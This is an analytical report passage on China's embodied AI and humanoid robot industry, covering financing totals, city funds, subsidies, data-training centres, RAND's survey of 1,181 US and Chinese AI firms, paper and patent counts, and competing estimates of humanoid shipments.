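Chinese embodied AI companies disclosed about 20 billion yuan of financing in the first quarter of 2026, according to CGTN, a state broadcaster. At that rate, they would raise 80 billion yuan a year. A tenth of the fund would add 5 billion yuan a year if spread over 20 years, or 10 billion if spread over ten. Matching the first-quarter rate would take 80% of the whole fund if it were spent over ten years, and more than the whole fund if it were spent over 20.

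CGTN called its figure incomplete, and Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) later reported a far higher one, 93.5 billion yuan in 322 deals, for the first half of the year. Both used data from the company ITJuzi. If the two counts were comparable, deals would have risen from about 50 in the first quarter to about 270 in the second. The increase probably reflects both a real surge and a later count that includes more kinds of company. By that later count, embodied AI raised nearly as much in six months as the national fund could invest across all fields in a year.

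### City funds and the $20 billion figure

The city of Beijing has launched a 15-year, 100 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer. That averages 6.7 billion yuan a year, or 3.3 billion for robotics if the city divides the money equally between the two. Shanghai has a much smaller fund for embodied AI alone. It had raised 560 million yuan of its 1 billion target at its first closing, when a fund accepts its initial commitments and can begin to invest. Its backers included state-owned investors such as Pudong Venture Capital. The average embodied AI deal in the first half of 2026 was about 290 million yuan, according to Yicai's figures, so the money raised at the first closing would have paid for about two deals of that size.

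Zhang Xinyue added up the city funds in *Local Governments Commit Over 70 Billion Yuan to Humanoid Robotics*, an April 2025 article for the technology site TMTPost. Five funds of 10 billion yuan each, in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Suzhou and Chengdu, made up most of the total. The Shenzhen and Chengdu funds also cover AI in general, and the count included funds still in preparation. The total consisted mostly of announced fund sizes, although the title describes the money as committed.

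A few weeks later, a May 2025 report by Reuters (2025) gave a much larger figure, saying that over $20 billion "has been allocated to the sector over the past year". The claim that China has spent more than $20 billion on robotics subsidies seems to come from this report. Reuters attributed the figure to official announcements but did not list them or explain the calculation. The preceding sentence in the report was about generous subsidies for humanoid companies, and some readers took the $20 billion to be subsidies too. Digital Watch's *China bets big on humanoid robots to transform factories*, for instance, refers to "over $20 billion in recent subsidies".

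Reuters most likely got its figure by adding up fund sizes. Zhang Xinyue's 70 billion yuan was worth only $9.7 billion, but adding Beijing's 100 billion yuan fund brings the total to about $23 billion. Morgan Stanley reached a similar figure by counting funds. It found that cities had set up investment funds of more than $26 billion since late 2024, according to PYMNTS's *China Looks to Become Leader in Humanoid Robots Sector*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of February 2026. If the Reuters figure has the same basis, it measures how much equity a group of funds might buy over many years, partly in companies unrelated to robots. It should not be quoted as a subsidy or a year's spending.

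### What the funds have bought

Actual investments are better evidence than fund sizes, though the amounts are often secret. Yicai reported that a separate national fund for the AI industry had invested in Galbot and in Deep Robotics, a maker of four-legged robots. Investors backed by local governments, including Shenzhen Capital Group, had funded at least 12 companies, and the state-owned carmakers SAIC and BAIC had also invested. Yicai did not describe any of the recipients as a world model developer. Galbot trains control models for its robots, so some of the money may well support work on world models, but the publicly known state investments so far are in robot companies.

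Private investors were at least as active as state investors. HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, joined 20 financing rounds in the half-year, and the delivery company Meituan and its affiliates backed seven firms. Because the financing totals mix state and private money, we cannot tell from them how much of the boom depends on the state. Private investors may also be investing because the state favors the industry, or because they expect state customers to buy its products.

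The totals also count some money twice, because robot companies have begun to invest in each other while still raising money themselves. Yao (2026), in *Linkerbot Backs a Fund as "Raise and Invest" Becomes Embodied AI Firms' New Play*, cites a count of 29 such companies that had together made more than 100 outside investments. AgiBot alone made 37 in 23 months. A home robot company founded in March 2026 made its first investment in June.

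In April 2026, for example, the robot-hand maker Linkerbot raised money from investors that included a fund for Beijing's Zhongguancun science district. By August it was putting 10 million yuan into a 100 million yuan fund with a district government in Zhejiang province, to back robotics projects mainly in that district. If that fund invests in a maker of robot joints, the same 10 million yuan can be counted in Linkerbot's financing, in the size of the fund and in the joint maker's financing.

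### Subsidies and state customers

Direct subsidies come mostly from cities and districts, in modest amounts. Reuters found that humanoid makers and their suppliers in Wuhan could receive up to 5 million yuan once they reached targets for purchases and sales, along with free office space. A Beijing fund set up in 2023 offered up to 30 million yuan to companies speeding up work on their first products. Some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of innovation projects in automation, according to MERICS.

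Heise's *Humanoid Robots* reports that buyers can also get refunds of up to 10% of the purchase price. MERICS puts the average price of an industrial humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, so a 10% refund would lower the bottom of that range to 270,000. That is still well above the break-even price of 160,000 yuan estimated by Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, assuming the robot replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and has to pay for itself in two years. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, which would reduce the break-even price to 80,000 yuan unless the robot works two shifts. The refund may persuade a company to try a robot, but it does little to make the robot economical.

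Company accounts are the best place to look for subsidies, because listed companies have to report the government grants they receive. UBTech is listed in Hong Kong. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that Unitree became the first humanoid maker on the mainland's A-share market on 19 August 2026. Unitree said it made a profit of over 278 million yuan on revenue of 1.7 billion in 2025. The first step in judging how far such a profit depends on the state is to subtract the grants. If a company with the same profit had received, say, 100 million yuan in grants, they would account for more than a third of its profit. Even a full list of grants would understate the support, because it would omit refunds to customers, most of the benefit of free premises, and sales to the state, which accountants treat as ordinary revenue.

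Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents and found that state procurement of humanoids and related technology rose 45-fold, from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024, though the 2024 total was still only about $30 million. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of more than 2 billion yuan in orders for 2025, many of them from state-owned enterprises that wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment. The two figures are not directly comparable because Morgan Stanley's includes private customers. Still, they suggest that the state matters more to robot makers as a customer than as a source of grants, since a company can survive the loss of a 5 million yuan subsidy more easily than the loss of its largest group of buyers.

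### Training centres

State-funded training centres combine subsidies with state purchases. More than 70 were operating by the end of June 2026, with another 46 planned or under construction, according to a CAICT count reported by TechNode. They are in more than half of China's provincial-level regions, and 86% of the centres include factory work.

Workers at a centre make robots repeat everyday tasks and record each attempt. Some wear virtual reality headsets and exoskeletons to do this (SiliconANGLE, *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots*, 2026). The recordings include camera images, the position and speed of each joint, and readings of touch, pressure and force, according to Humanoid.guide's *China Expands Humanoid Robot Training Centres*. Producing these paired records of sensing and action takes a lot of labour. The manager of one centre told The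 Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that even one basic skill requires thousands of sets of data.

Governments and companies split the costs in different ways. In Beijing's Shijingshan district, the government supplied the premises, funding and access to workplaces for a centre with over 100 humanoids, while a robotics company supplied the equipment and staff, according to the Beijing municipal government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan*. A larger centre opened in the same district in 2025, with more than 10,000 square metres of full-scale replicas of 16 settings. China Daily (2025) put its capacity at over six million data entries a year. In Shanghai, the authorities gave AgiBot rent-free premises, where 200 people operated about 100 robots for 17 hours a day in 2025.

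Governments rarely publish what a centre costs. At MERICS's average prices, 100 humanoids cost 30 to 50 million yuan. Two hundred operators at 80,000 yuan a year, the wage in Guotai's calculation, add 16 million. A centre of AgiBot's size would therefore cost very roughly 46 to 66 million yuan in its first year, excluding the building. Seventy such centres would cost 3.2 to 4.6 billion yuan and hold 7,000 robots. The true totals are probably lower, since centres with 100 robots are likely among the larger ones and bulk buyers may pay less.

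A few billion yuan is small compared with the 93.5 billion that the industry raised in half a year, but large compared with a robot maker's sales. An order of 7,000 robots would equal more than half of China's humanoid output in 2025, and MERICS lists training centres first among the main users of that output. Rising sales are therefore not necessarily a sign of demand. A city that buys robots to collect data is paying for research into what they might do later, and its purchase does not show that they can already do useful work. Given the duplication that CAICT found among the centres, some of that research may also be of little value.

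### Chinese and American money

According to the Stanford figures that Irdi cites, private AI investment in 2025 was 23 times as large in the United States as in China ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion). These figures exclude government funds, so they understate China's total, but the trillion-yuan fund would not close the gap. If it raised its full target and invested all of it in AI over ten years, it would add about $14 billion a year to the Chinese figure, and the American total would still be almost 11 times as large. Such figures also exclude what established companies spend from their own revenue, which in the United States includes much of the spending on robots, such as Tesla's on its Optimus humanoid.

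The Stanford figures cover all of AI, so they are of very little use for judging investment in robotics. They also fit badly with the Chinese data. Yicai's total for embodied AI in the first half of 2026 was $13.8 billion, more than Stanford found for all Chinese AI in 2025. Part of the gap reflects a fivefold growth in investment from the first half of 2025, but the two sources almost certainly define AI investment differently as well. ITJuzi's total includes deals with state investors.

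The consultancy McKinsey has counted about 50 humanoid robot companies worldwide that have raised at least $100 million, with about 20 in China and 15 in North America. Fortune (2025) reported the count, along with McKinsey partner Ani Kelkar's view that China leads partly because of government incentives for making components and adopting robots. The count doesn't show that Chinese companies have raised more money in total, because a company that has raised $2 billion counts the same as one that has raised $100 million.

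Investors worldwide put $4.39 billion into humanoid start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Tracxn data in IntelliNews' *China leads global humanoid robot investment race* (2026). That is less than a third of what Yicai reported for Chinese embodied AI over the same six months, but embodied AI is a broader category that also includes four-legged robots and makers of parts, data and control software. Because the choice of category can change the total threefold, a Chinese total from one database can't be reliably compared with an American total from another. The available evidence suggests that American investors spend far more on AI in general, but that the two countries are close enough in humanoids that the definition could decide which ranks first.

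### The bubble warning

The NDRC, the planning agency that runs the trillion-yuan fund, has also warned about too much investment. In November 2025, a month before the fund opened, its spokeswoman Li Chao said the humanoid industry faced the problem of "balancing the speed of growth against the risk of bubbles", Fortune reported. China had more than 150 humanoid makers by then, many with similar products. According to MERICS, the agency worried that an overcrowded market would create overcapacity and leave less money for research. The January 2026 rules for government funds also aim to prevent copycat competition and avoid crowding out private capital.

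Some investors had reached the same view earlier. In April 2025, Zhu Xiaohu of the venture capital firm GSR Ventures warned of a "mass exit" from humanoids because he saw many investors but no clear business model. More investors came in over the next year, and in the first half of 2026, nineteen embodied AI companies joined the industry's three early unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion). Anyone who had followed Zhu's advice would have missed the largest rise in valuations so far, though he could still be right, since investment also rises quickly in a bubble.

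The usual reply to such warnings is that wasteful competition shows which companies are good, as it did with electric cars. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe how Chinese provinces competed to build up their own carmakers, with "staggering levels of economic waste" and far too many factories. The same competition also produced real technical advances and an industry that leads the world. MERICS describes the electric car race as one between a leading Western company, Tesla, and many state-supported Chinese rivals that learned to build cheaply. It thinks China's strength in hardware could eventually make it similarly dominant in robotics.

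The comparison with electric cars is reasonable for manufacturing, because the two share batteries, sensors and motors with robots, and several carmakers now build both. It is weaker for demand. Buyers already knew what a car was for, so a subsidy only had to make the electric version cheaper or more attractive than the petrol one. Most humanoids cannot yet do a job well enough to justify their price, and cheaper production alone won't fix that if the control models remain unreliable. Chibo Tang of the venture capital firm Gobi Partners told Chan Ho-Him that the uses were still too limited for real mass production. Electric cars are also a favourable example to choose. Fortune's report on the NDRC warning compared humanoids with bike-sharing and semiconductors, where overspending ended in shake-outs that wiped out smaller companies.

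Local governments may also have less money to spend this time. Many of them borrowed heavily over the past decade to pay for infrastructure and manufacturing, including electric car factories, and Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer doubt that these governments can keep financing embodied AI companies for as long as the technology may need. A city can announce a 10 billion yuan fund without having the money, but it needs cash to pay for robots, operators and refunds.

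## Counts of companies, papers and patents

Counts of companies, research papers and patents describe what people are already working on, while plans and fund sizes mostly describe what officials hope will happen. Researchers can in principle make the same count in both countries, but few have done so for embodied AI. *AI Development in the United States and China*, the most careful comparison yet, covers companies. The American research organisation RAND published it on 17 August 2026 after compiling a list of 1,181 firms that develop AI.

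### How RAND compiled its list

RAND's researchers set out to test two common worries in Washington. One was that American developers had bet too heavily on the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, while China was also backing alternatives such as neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's circuitry. The other was that the United States had fallen behind in embodied AI. In the report's introduction, which Zhou (2026) reproduced in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, they point out that much of what people claim about the two industries is based on a few famous companies and on national planning documents. They thought the worries mattered because the United States might be poorly placed to reach general AI first if scaling up language models stopped improving them.

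According to an abridged translation of the report in the Chinese journal Wenhua Zongheng (2026), RAND drew 26,629 candidates from databases of people's careers, scientific papers and patents, and from several rankings of AI companies. It kept only for-profit companies with headquarters in the United States or China that develop, train or release AI models or systems and do the core work themselves. That excluded firms that only install other companies' models or supply only computing power or data. RAND also required direct evidence, such as a named model, a description of how the company trained it, a technical paper or an established research department. This left 743 American and 438 Chinese companies, fewer than one in 20 of the candidates.

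Language models did most of the sorting. According to Huxiu's *RAND Combed Through 1,181 Chinese and American AI Companies* (2026), the researchers told the model to exclude a company if the model's reasons for including it contained a word such as "possibly" or "appears". A search agent, running mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then made about thirty targeted searches on each remaining company and recorded a standard set of variables, such as what the company makes and which industries it serves.

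To check the agent's work, people coded 25 randomly chosen companies without seeing its answers. The researchers dropped the variables on which the people and the agent often disagreed, and agreement on each remaining variable was above 90%.

Twenty-five companies is a small sample for checking so large a dataset. Agreement above 90% means at least 23 matches, and 23 matches are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 74% to 99%. The check is even weaker for rare traits. Only about 6% of the companies on the list make humanoids, so a random 25 would probably include one or two. If RAND scored humanoids as a separate yes-or-no question, an agent that always answered "no" would have matched the human coders about 94% of the time and passed. Nothing suggests that the agent did this, but the check could not have ruled it out.

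### What the companies make

The clearest difference is in hardware. RAND found that 61% of the American companies sell only software, compared with 26% of the Chinese ones. *61% vs. 26%* (Tian Feng, 2026), an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, calls this "the number behind the real US-China AI divide". The table gives RAND's percentages for several products and industries, and the approximate numbers of companies calculated from them. A company can appear in more than one row.

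| What the company makes or serves | US share | Chinese share | US companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% | 26% | 453 | 114 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 53 |
| Ground robots, including four-legged ones | 16% | 24% | 119 | 105 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 7% | 14% | 52 | 61 |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 111 | 131 |
| Transport | 15% | 26% | 111 | 114 |
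| Energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 53 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 208 | 74 |
| Scientific research | 10% | 5% | 74 | 22 |

The percentages measure specialisation. Chinese AI developers are far more likely than American ones to make robots or serve factories. But the American list is about 70% longer, so a higher Chinese percentage doesn't always mean more Chinese companies. The United States has slightly more developers of ground robots, and the two countries have almost the same number in transport. Humanoids are the only category in which China has several times as many developers. Both counts are small, and because RAND rounded its percentages, the number of American humanoid developers could be anywhere from 12 to 18.

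The Chinese figure of 53 is also well below the more than 150 humanoid makers that China's planning agency reported in November 2025. Many of those makers may buy their control software, or there may be no public evidence that they train their own, in which case RAND was right to leave them out. RAND's search may also have missed some that do train models. The first explanation would mean that about two-thirds of China's humanoid makers are hardware firms, but we can't tell from RAND's data which explanation is right.

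RAND found little difference in the technology inside the two countries' products. Transformers were the most common design in both, at 28% of American companies and 27% of Chinese ones. Convolutional networks, an older design often used for images, accounted for 13% and 11%, and diffusion models, which generate images and video, for about 7% in each country. About 19% of companies in each country develop foundation models, the large general models that others adapt. RAND concluded that Chinese companies were not using a wider range of designs than American ones.

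That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the agent couldn't determine the design for 56% of the American companies and 68% of the Chinese ones. The 28% and 27% appear to be shares of all companies, including those whose design is unknown. If so, about 64% of the American companies with a known design use transformers, compared with 84% of the Chinese ones. The worry that China is more diversified would then look even less justified, although companies that publish their methods may not be typical of the rest.

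Companies in two countries can also use a technique at the same rate but for different purposes. In both China and the United States, 19% of the companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. American companies mostly use it to make language models give answers that people prefer, while Chinese companies mostly use it to control robots, cars and production lines.

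According to Huxiu, China's plans favour both alternatives to the transformer and embodied AI, but only embodied AI shows up in what companies do. It concludes that a government can supply money, orders and places to test a product but can't easily dictate a technical design, and that Chinese companies build robots chiefly because China has so many factories, vehicles and power lines that could use them. The point about demand is plausible and fits the high Chinese shares in manufacturing, transport and energy. But the comparison isn't a clean test of policy, because embodied AI has had dedicated city funds, training centres and a campaign with quotas, which is much stronger support than a mention of neuromorphic computing in a plan. Some Chinese work on alternatives may also have gone unnoticed, because a high proportion of designs are unknown.

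RAND's researchers treat China's wider range of physical AI companies as a hedge, which American industry lacks, against the possibility that more powerful AI will require robots, world models and learning from physical environments. If it doesn't, China will have spent a lot of money on a hedge it didn't need.

### What a list of companies can miss

RAND collected its data in January and February 2026, so most of the 322 financing deals that Yicai counted for Chinese embodied AI in the first half of the year came too late to affect the list. In both countries, foundings of the listed companies peaked between 2014 and 2018, so the list covers older AI developers better than recent robot start-ups.

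Missing information is a more serious problem because it affects the two countries unequally. The evidence came mainly from English-language sources. Fewer Chinese engineers have public career profiles, so a search for companies that employ machine learning engineers finds fewer Chinese companies. Much Chinese development also takes place inside state-owned companies, banks, telecoms operators and the electricity grid, which have little reason to advertise it. RAND therefore treats the Chinese counts as minimums. The percentages may also be wrong, but it is hard to guess in which direction. A robot maker that exhibits abroad is easier to find in English than a bank's internal AI team, which would inflate the Chinese share in robotics. However, a small supplier of factory robots in Guangdong may be as hard to find as the bank's team.

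By design, the list leaves out universities and state research institutes and does not account for company size. A start-up with ten employees counts the same as BYD, whose driving models RAND gives as an example, and Tesla counts as at most one of the 15 or so American humanoid developers, however much it spends on Optimus. The Chinese companies are also more likely to have a large parent, as 56.6% belong to diversified groups, compared with 28.8% of the American ones. The list does not reflect the advantages of a robot developer inside a carmaker, which may have a factory where its robots can practise and no need to raise money.

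RAND found that about 15% of the American companies and 17% of the Chinese ones had released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. These similar shares don't show how widely each country's models are used or whether its leading suppliers release their flagship models. RAND also examined OpenRouter, a platform that lets software developers use models from many suppliers. Usage of Chinese models there rose from almost nothing at the end of 2024 to roughly the level of American ones by April 2026. Six of the platform's nine busiest suppliers were Chinese, and all six had released their flagship models openly. Google was the only American supplier among the nine to release open weights, and it did so only for small models. However, OpenRouter's users are unusually price-sensitive, and another RAND study put the Chinese share of worldwide use at only about 13%.

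The figures on military ties need the most caution, because they are better evidence of what companies disclose than of how closely they work with their armed forces. The agent found evidence of AI work with the national armed forces for 30.0% of the American companies (about 223) and 16.2% of the Chinese ones (about 71). RAND warns that the Chinese figure is probably too low. China publishes little about its defence work, and state institutions, which the list excludes, do much of it. An American start-up can also use a Pentagon contract to impress investors, whereas a Chinese company that publicised similar work would risk American sanctions. The same problem affects the share of companies that serve the defence sector, which RAND put at 13% in the United States and 4% in China.

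Other counts of AI companies give very different ratios between the two countries. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, put the number of AI companies in the United States at 9,500, nearly five times as many as in China. Its figures came from the business database Crunchbase, whose AI category includes firms that merely apply AI. China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap* cites a Stanford count of 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States in 2025 alone, more than twice as many as on RAND's entire American list. China Daily reported that a Beijing think tank, the Bayuegua Institute, had placed 51 Chinese companies and 37 American ones among the world's top 100. RAND's ratio of 1.7 American companies to each Chinese one falls between ITIF's and the Bayuegua Institute's. RAND's count is the most useful of the four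 because it uses a strict definition and its search instructions are published, so others can at least see what it counted.

Local Chinese figures are even larger. Hannas and colleagues cite an official claim that Haidian, a single district of Beijing, has 297 embodied AI companies, while RAND found 159 AI developers of all kinds in the whole city. A district that competes for investment will tend to use a broad definition, and its list may well include parts suppliers and robot distributors.

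### Papers on embodied AI

Universities do much of the research that RAND's list leaves out. In their study for CSET, Hannas and colleagues counted Chinese papers on embodied AI by searching titles and abstracts for two Chinese and three English versions of "embodied intelligence" or "embodied AI". They searched CNKI, a large Chinese academic database, and CSET's own collection, which merges several international databases. After removing duplicates, they kept papers from January 2022 to September 2025 with at least one author at a Chinese institution.

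The number of papers rose briefly in the first quarter of 2023, then rose continuously from the second quarter and spiked in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua University produced the most papers (43), followed by Peking University (26), Zhejiang University (17) and Beihang University (16). Nine of the twelve most productive institutions are in Beijing or Shanghai.

The top twelve institutions' totals add up to 199 papers over 45 months, which is small for a national priority, and some joint papers may be counted more than once. The search method probably explains much of this. A paper on robot grasping, or on a VLA, doesn't count unless its title or abstract contains one of the five phrases. The method therefore measures how often researchers use a label, and that label became more attractive during the period. The spike came in the quarter after Premier Li Qiang first included embodied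 AI in the Government Work Report. Few research teams can start and finish a project in that time, but a team with a robotics paper almost ready could easily add the word "embodied" to the abstract. Some of the growth is surely real, given the new laboratories and companies, but the count doesn't separate new research from relabeling.

Hannas and colleagues suggest that the brief rise in early 2023 coincided with the appearance of embodied AI centres in Beijing and Shanghai. But by their own chronology, the Beijing centre opened in November 2023, at least seven months after the first quarter ended. The centres are more plausibly linked to the later growth.

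The analysis shows that Chinese interest in embodied AI grew, and where, but it has no American figures, so it can't show that China publishes more than the United States or that China's share is rising. Using it as evidence of a Chinese lead would require running the same search for American institutions and accounting for the possibility that American researchers prefer terms such as "robot learning" for the same work.

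The analysis does show who does the research. The state-owned telecoms operator China Unicom, with 11 papers, is the only company among the 25 most productive institutions. Two of the top twelve, Beihang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, with 29 papers between them, belong to a group of universities known as the Seven Sons for their ties to the Chinese military. RAND's figure for Chinese military ties omits universities, so it would miss any defence work they do.

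Universities also supply the industry with people. According to Hannas and colleagues, Tsinghua alumni had helped found 18 embodied AI companies by 2025, and eight leading universities planned to offer degrees in the subject. Graduates of those programs won't reach companies for several years.

For AI as a whole, Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, ranks China first in publications and patents, as *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* reports (Rogelberg, 2026). Futurism's account of the index adds that China also leads in citations. That lead only partly answers the usual objection that China produces many papers but few researchers read them, because a country with many researchers also has many people who cite their colleagues.

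### Patents on AI and robots

Patent figures look even more favourable to China, which accounted for over 74% of AI patents in 2024, according to Futurism. This figure again covers all of AI, so a patent on a method for recommending videos counts the same as one on a robot's grip.

*The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) makes the most useful comparison specific to robots. It uses records from more than 90 patent offices and counts patent families, so an invention filed in five countries counts once. It sorts inventions from 1980 to 2019 into three separate groups, using patent office categories, keywords and text analysis. Core AI covers general methods such as machine learning. Traditional robots follow fixed rules. AI-enhanced robots have learning, perception or similar functions built in, which makes this group the nearest equivalent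 to embodied AI.

Patenting of AI-enhanced robots accelerated sharply from the early 2010s, while patenting of traditional robots grew more gradually. Guidetti and colleagues cite earlier estimates that patent applications for AI in robotics and control grew by about 55% a year between 2013 and 2016, or almost fourfold over the three years.

The researchers then asked whether patents in core AI and in AI-enhanced robots move together over the long run. They used a test for cointegration. Let Aₜ be a country's core AI patents in year t, and Rₜ its patents for AI-enhanced robots. Both may grow for decades without settling around any average. In the simplest case, they are cointegrated if some fixed number β exists for which the gap

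uₜ = Rₜ − βAₜ

keeps returning to a stable level instead of drifting away. Suppose β is 0.1. Robot patents then tend to rise by one for every ten additional core AI patents, and if they run ahead of that for a few years, the two series later come back into line.

Guidetti and colleagues found a strong relationship of this kind in China and a weaker one in the United States, with Europe, Japan and South Korea in between. Universities and the public sector also contributed a substantial share of China's patents, while American patenting was more market-oriented. This fits RAND's description of the two industries, in which American companies sell mostly software and Chinese companies put much of their AI into machines.

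Cointegration measures how closely two series are linked, not how large they are. A country with 100 core AI patents and 10 robot patents a year could pass the test as easily as one with 10,000 and 1,000. Cointegration also does not show that advances in AI caused the advances in robots. In China, something else may have raised both patent counts, and an obvious candidate is the way the state rewarded patenting.

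For years, many Chinese local governments paid companies and universities to file patents. In 2021, the national patent office told them to stop paying for applications that year and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. Patents could also help a company qualify for tax relief as a high-technology enterprise and help an academic win promotion. Such rules can make it worthwhile to patent an invention that nobody will use, or to split one invention into several patents. These incentives apply to all fields at once, so they could produce part of the common trend that Guidetti and colleagues found.

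American patent counts, by contrast, miss some work because many AI developers keep their training methods secret instead of patenting them. Guidetti and colleagues acknowledge that trade secrets and strategic filing affect patent data, but they still consider patents a particularly informative source for fast-moving technologies.

Analysts can partly correct for quality by counting only patents that an office has granted, that were filed in several countries, or whose owners kept paying renewal fees. They can also weight each patent by how often later ones cite it. Each correction has a drawback. Owners who sell only at home have little reason to file abroad, however good the invention, and recent patents have not had time to collect citations. An uncorrected figure such as 74% measures filing activity and is a poor guide to who has the better robots.

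The robot patent data also end in 2019, more than three years before Beijing's notice of May 2023 put embodied AI on the policy agenda, so they can't show whether the present campaign has worked. They do suggest that AI and robotics were already closely connected in China before the campaign, which makes it harder to credit recent policy with creating that connection.

### Comparing the three counts

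The company and patent data both indicate that AI and robotics are more closely connected in China than in the United States. CSET's paper counts cover only one country, so they can't be used to compare the two, but their growth is what one would expect if the connection were closer in China. The company and paper counts both show a concentration in Beijing, which has more than a third of the Chinese developers on RAND's list and seven of CSET's twelve leading institutions.

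The agreement among the three counts is weaker evidence because they are not independent. RAND used papers and patents to find many of its candidate companies, so a robotics company that publishes or patents heavily was more likely to be listed. A change in Chinese publishing habits or patent subsidies could therefore affect all three counts.

Which country is ahead depends on what is counted. The United States has more AI developers by RAND's definition, while China has far more AI patents. In embodied AI, the only clear numerical lead is in companies that develop humanoids, where China has about 38 more than the United States. The counts also cover different groups and periods: companies in early 2026, mostly universities up to September 2025, and patent applicants of all kinds up to 2019.

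None of these counts isolates world models. CSET's search phrases would miss a world model paper that didn't mention embodiment, and the patent categories group all AI-enhanced robots together. RAND's nearest figure is the share of companies that work with three-dimensional spatial data, which is 36% in China (roughly 158 companies) and 27% in the United States (roughly 201). Many world models need such data, but mapping and medical imaging firms also use it.

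## Robots built, sold and put to work

China builds and installs more industrial robots and more humanoids than any other country, according to counts of machines. RAND's list of humanoid developers doesn't show how many robots each developer has built. Industrial robots and humanoids need to be considered separately, because a humanoid is worth its price only if embodied AI lets it do work that an industrial robot can't.

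### Industrial robots

Chinese factories had 2,027,000 industrial robots in 2024 and installed 295,000 that year, 54% of the world total, according to *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), by the trade body IFR. In 2025 China installed 354,000, or 59% of the total, according to IFR's newest figures, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States came second with almost 38,500, about a ninth of China's total. If Chinese factories scrapped no robots in 2025, they ended the year with nearly 2.4 million, just under half the world's stock.

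Chinese robot makers' share of their home market rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), then slipped to 55% in 2025. Chinese makers installed 15% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, while foreign suppliers installed 27% more, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Carmakers may be part of the reason, since they installed 38% more robots in 2025, and MERICS notes that foreign makers such as ABB and Fanuc still dominate the high end of the market.

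The IFR calculates that China has 166 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, fewer than the United States and far fewer than South Korea, which has 1,220.

China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, 200,000 more than its factories installed from domestic and foreign suppliers combined. Exports and unsold stock could explain some of the difference, and China's statistics office probably counts some machines that the IFR leaves out. Output grew another 29.1% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhuanet's *Industrial Robot Output Up 29.1% in First Three Quarters* (2026).

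China's two million industrial robots are poor evidence about embodied AI. An arm with a few joints, designed for one task, needs only a simple control scheme, which the IFR says makes it faster and more reliable than a humanoid at the same job. A factory that repeats one movement thousands of times a day has little reason to replace such an arm with a humanoid. The robots do show that China has the engineers, suppliers and customers to automate on a huge scale, which will help if humanoids become useful.

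### Why the humanoid counts differ

Suppose a maker has orders for 1,000 humanoids by the end of June. It has built 600. It has kept 100 of those to collect data, stored 50 in a warehouse and sent 450 to customers, who regularly use 300. A headline could use 1,000, 600, 450 or 300.

Published figures variously count robots produced, shipped or installed. MERICS puts China's 2025 output at 12,800 humanoids, about 90% of the world total and one for every 43 industrial robots. China's vice-minister of industry, Ke Jixin, has since given a much higher figure and forecast more than 100,000 for 2026 (Liu, 2026). The consultancy Interact Analysis also counts production (Wang, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted installations for 2025 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) but shipments for the first half of 2026 (Counterpoint Research, 2026).

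The market research firm IDC counts shipments too, but it estimated that orders had passed 35,000 by the end of 2025, about twice the number shipped. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) adds that IDC's definition includes "semi-human" machines, typically with a torso, a head and two arms. Morgan Stanley's forecasts are narrower, covering only sales to outside customers and omitting prototypes, trials and robots that makers use themselves, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). For the first half of 2026, the lowest independent count is from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026), and the highest is from IDC (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026).

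| Counted by | What it covers | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERICS | Produced in China | 12,800 | – |
| Industry ministry | Produced in China | about 20,000 | over 40,000 |
| Interact Analysis | Produced worldwide | over 20,000 | – |
| IDC | Shipped worldwide | about 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Counterpoint | Worldwide: installed in 2025, shipped in 2026 | about 16,000 | over 22,000 |
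| Smart Analytics Global | Shipped worldwide | – | about 19,100 |

The largest maker, AgiBot, shipped 8,400 humanoids in the half-year according to Smart Analytics Global and 8,600 according to IDC, whose data Gasgoo (2026) reported. The two firms' totals differ by nearly 6,000, so almost all of that gap must come from other makers. IDC's broad definition probably accounts for much of it.

The official Chinese figure is harder to reconcile with the others. It puts Chinese humanoid production in the first half of 2026 at least 15,000 above any of the three firms' estimates of worldwide shipments. Some of these robots may be in warehouses or at the makers' own data collection sites, and the ministry may count machines that the trackers don't consider humanoids. One Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers had shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments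 Surge in China* (2026). Another industry group put shipments at more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. This second figure is so close to the ministry's production total that it may well be the production total reported as shipments.

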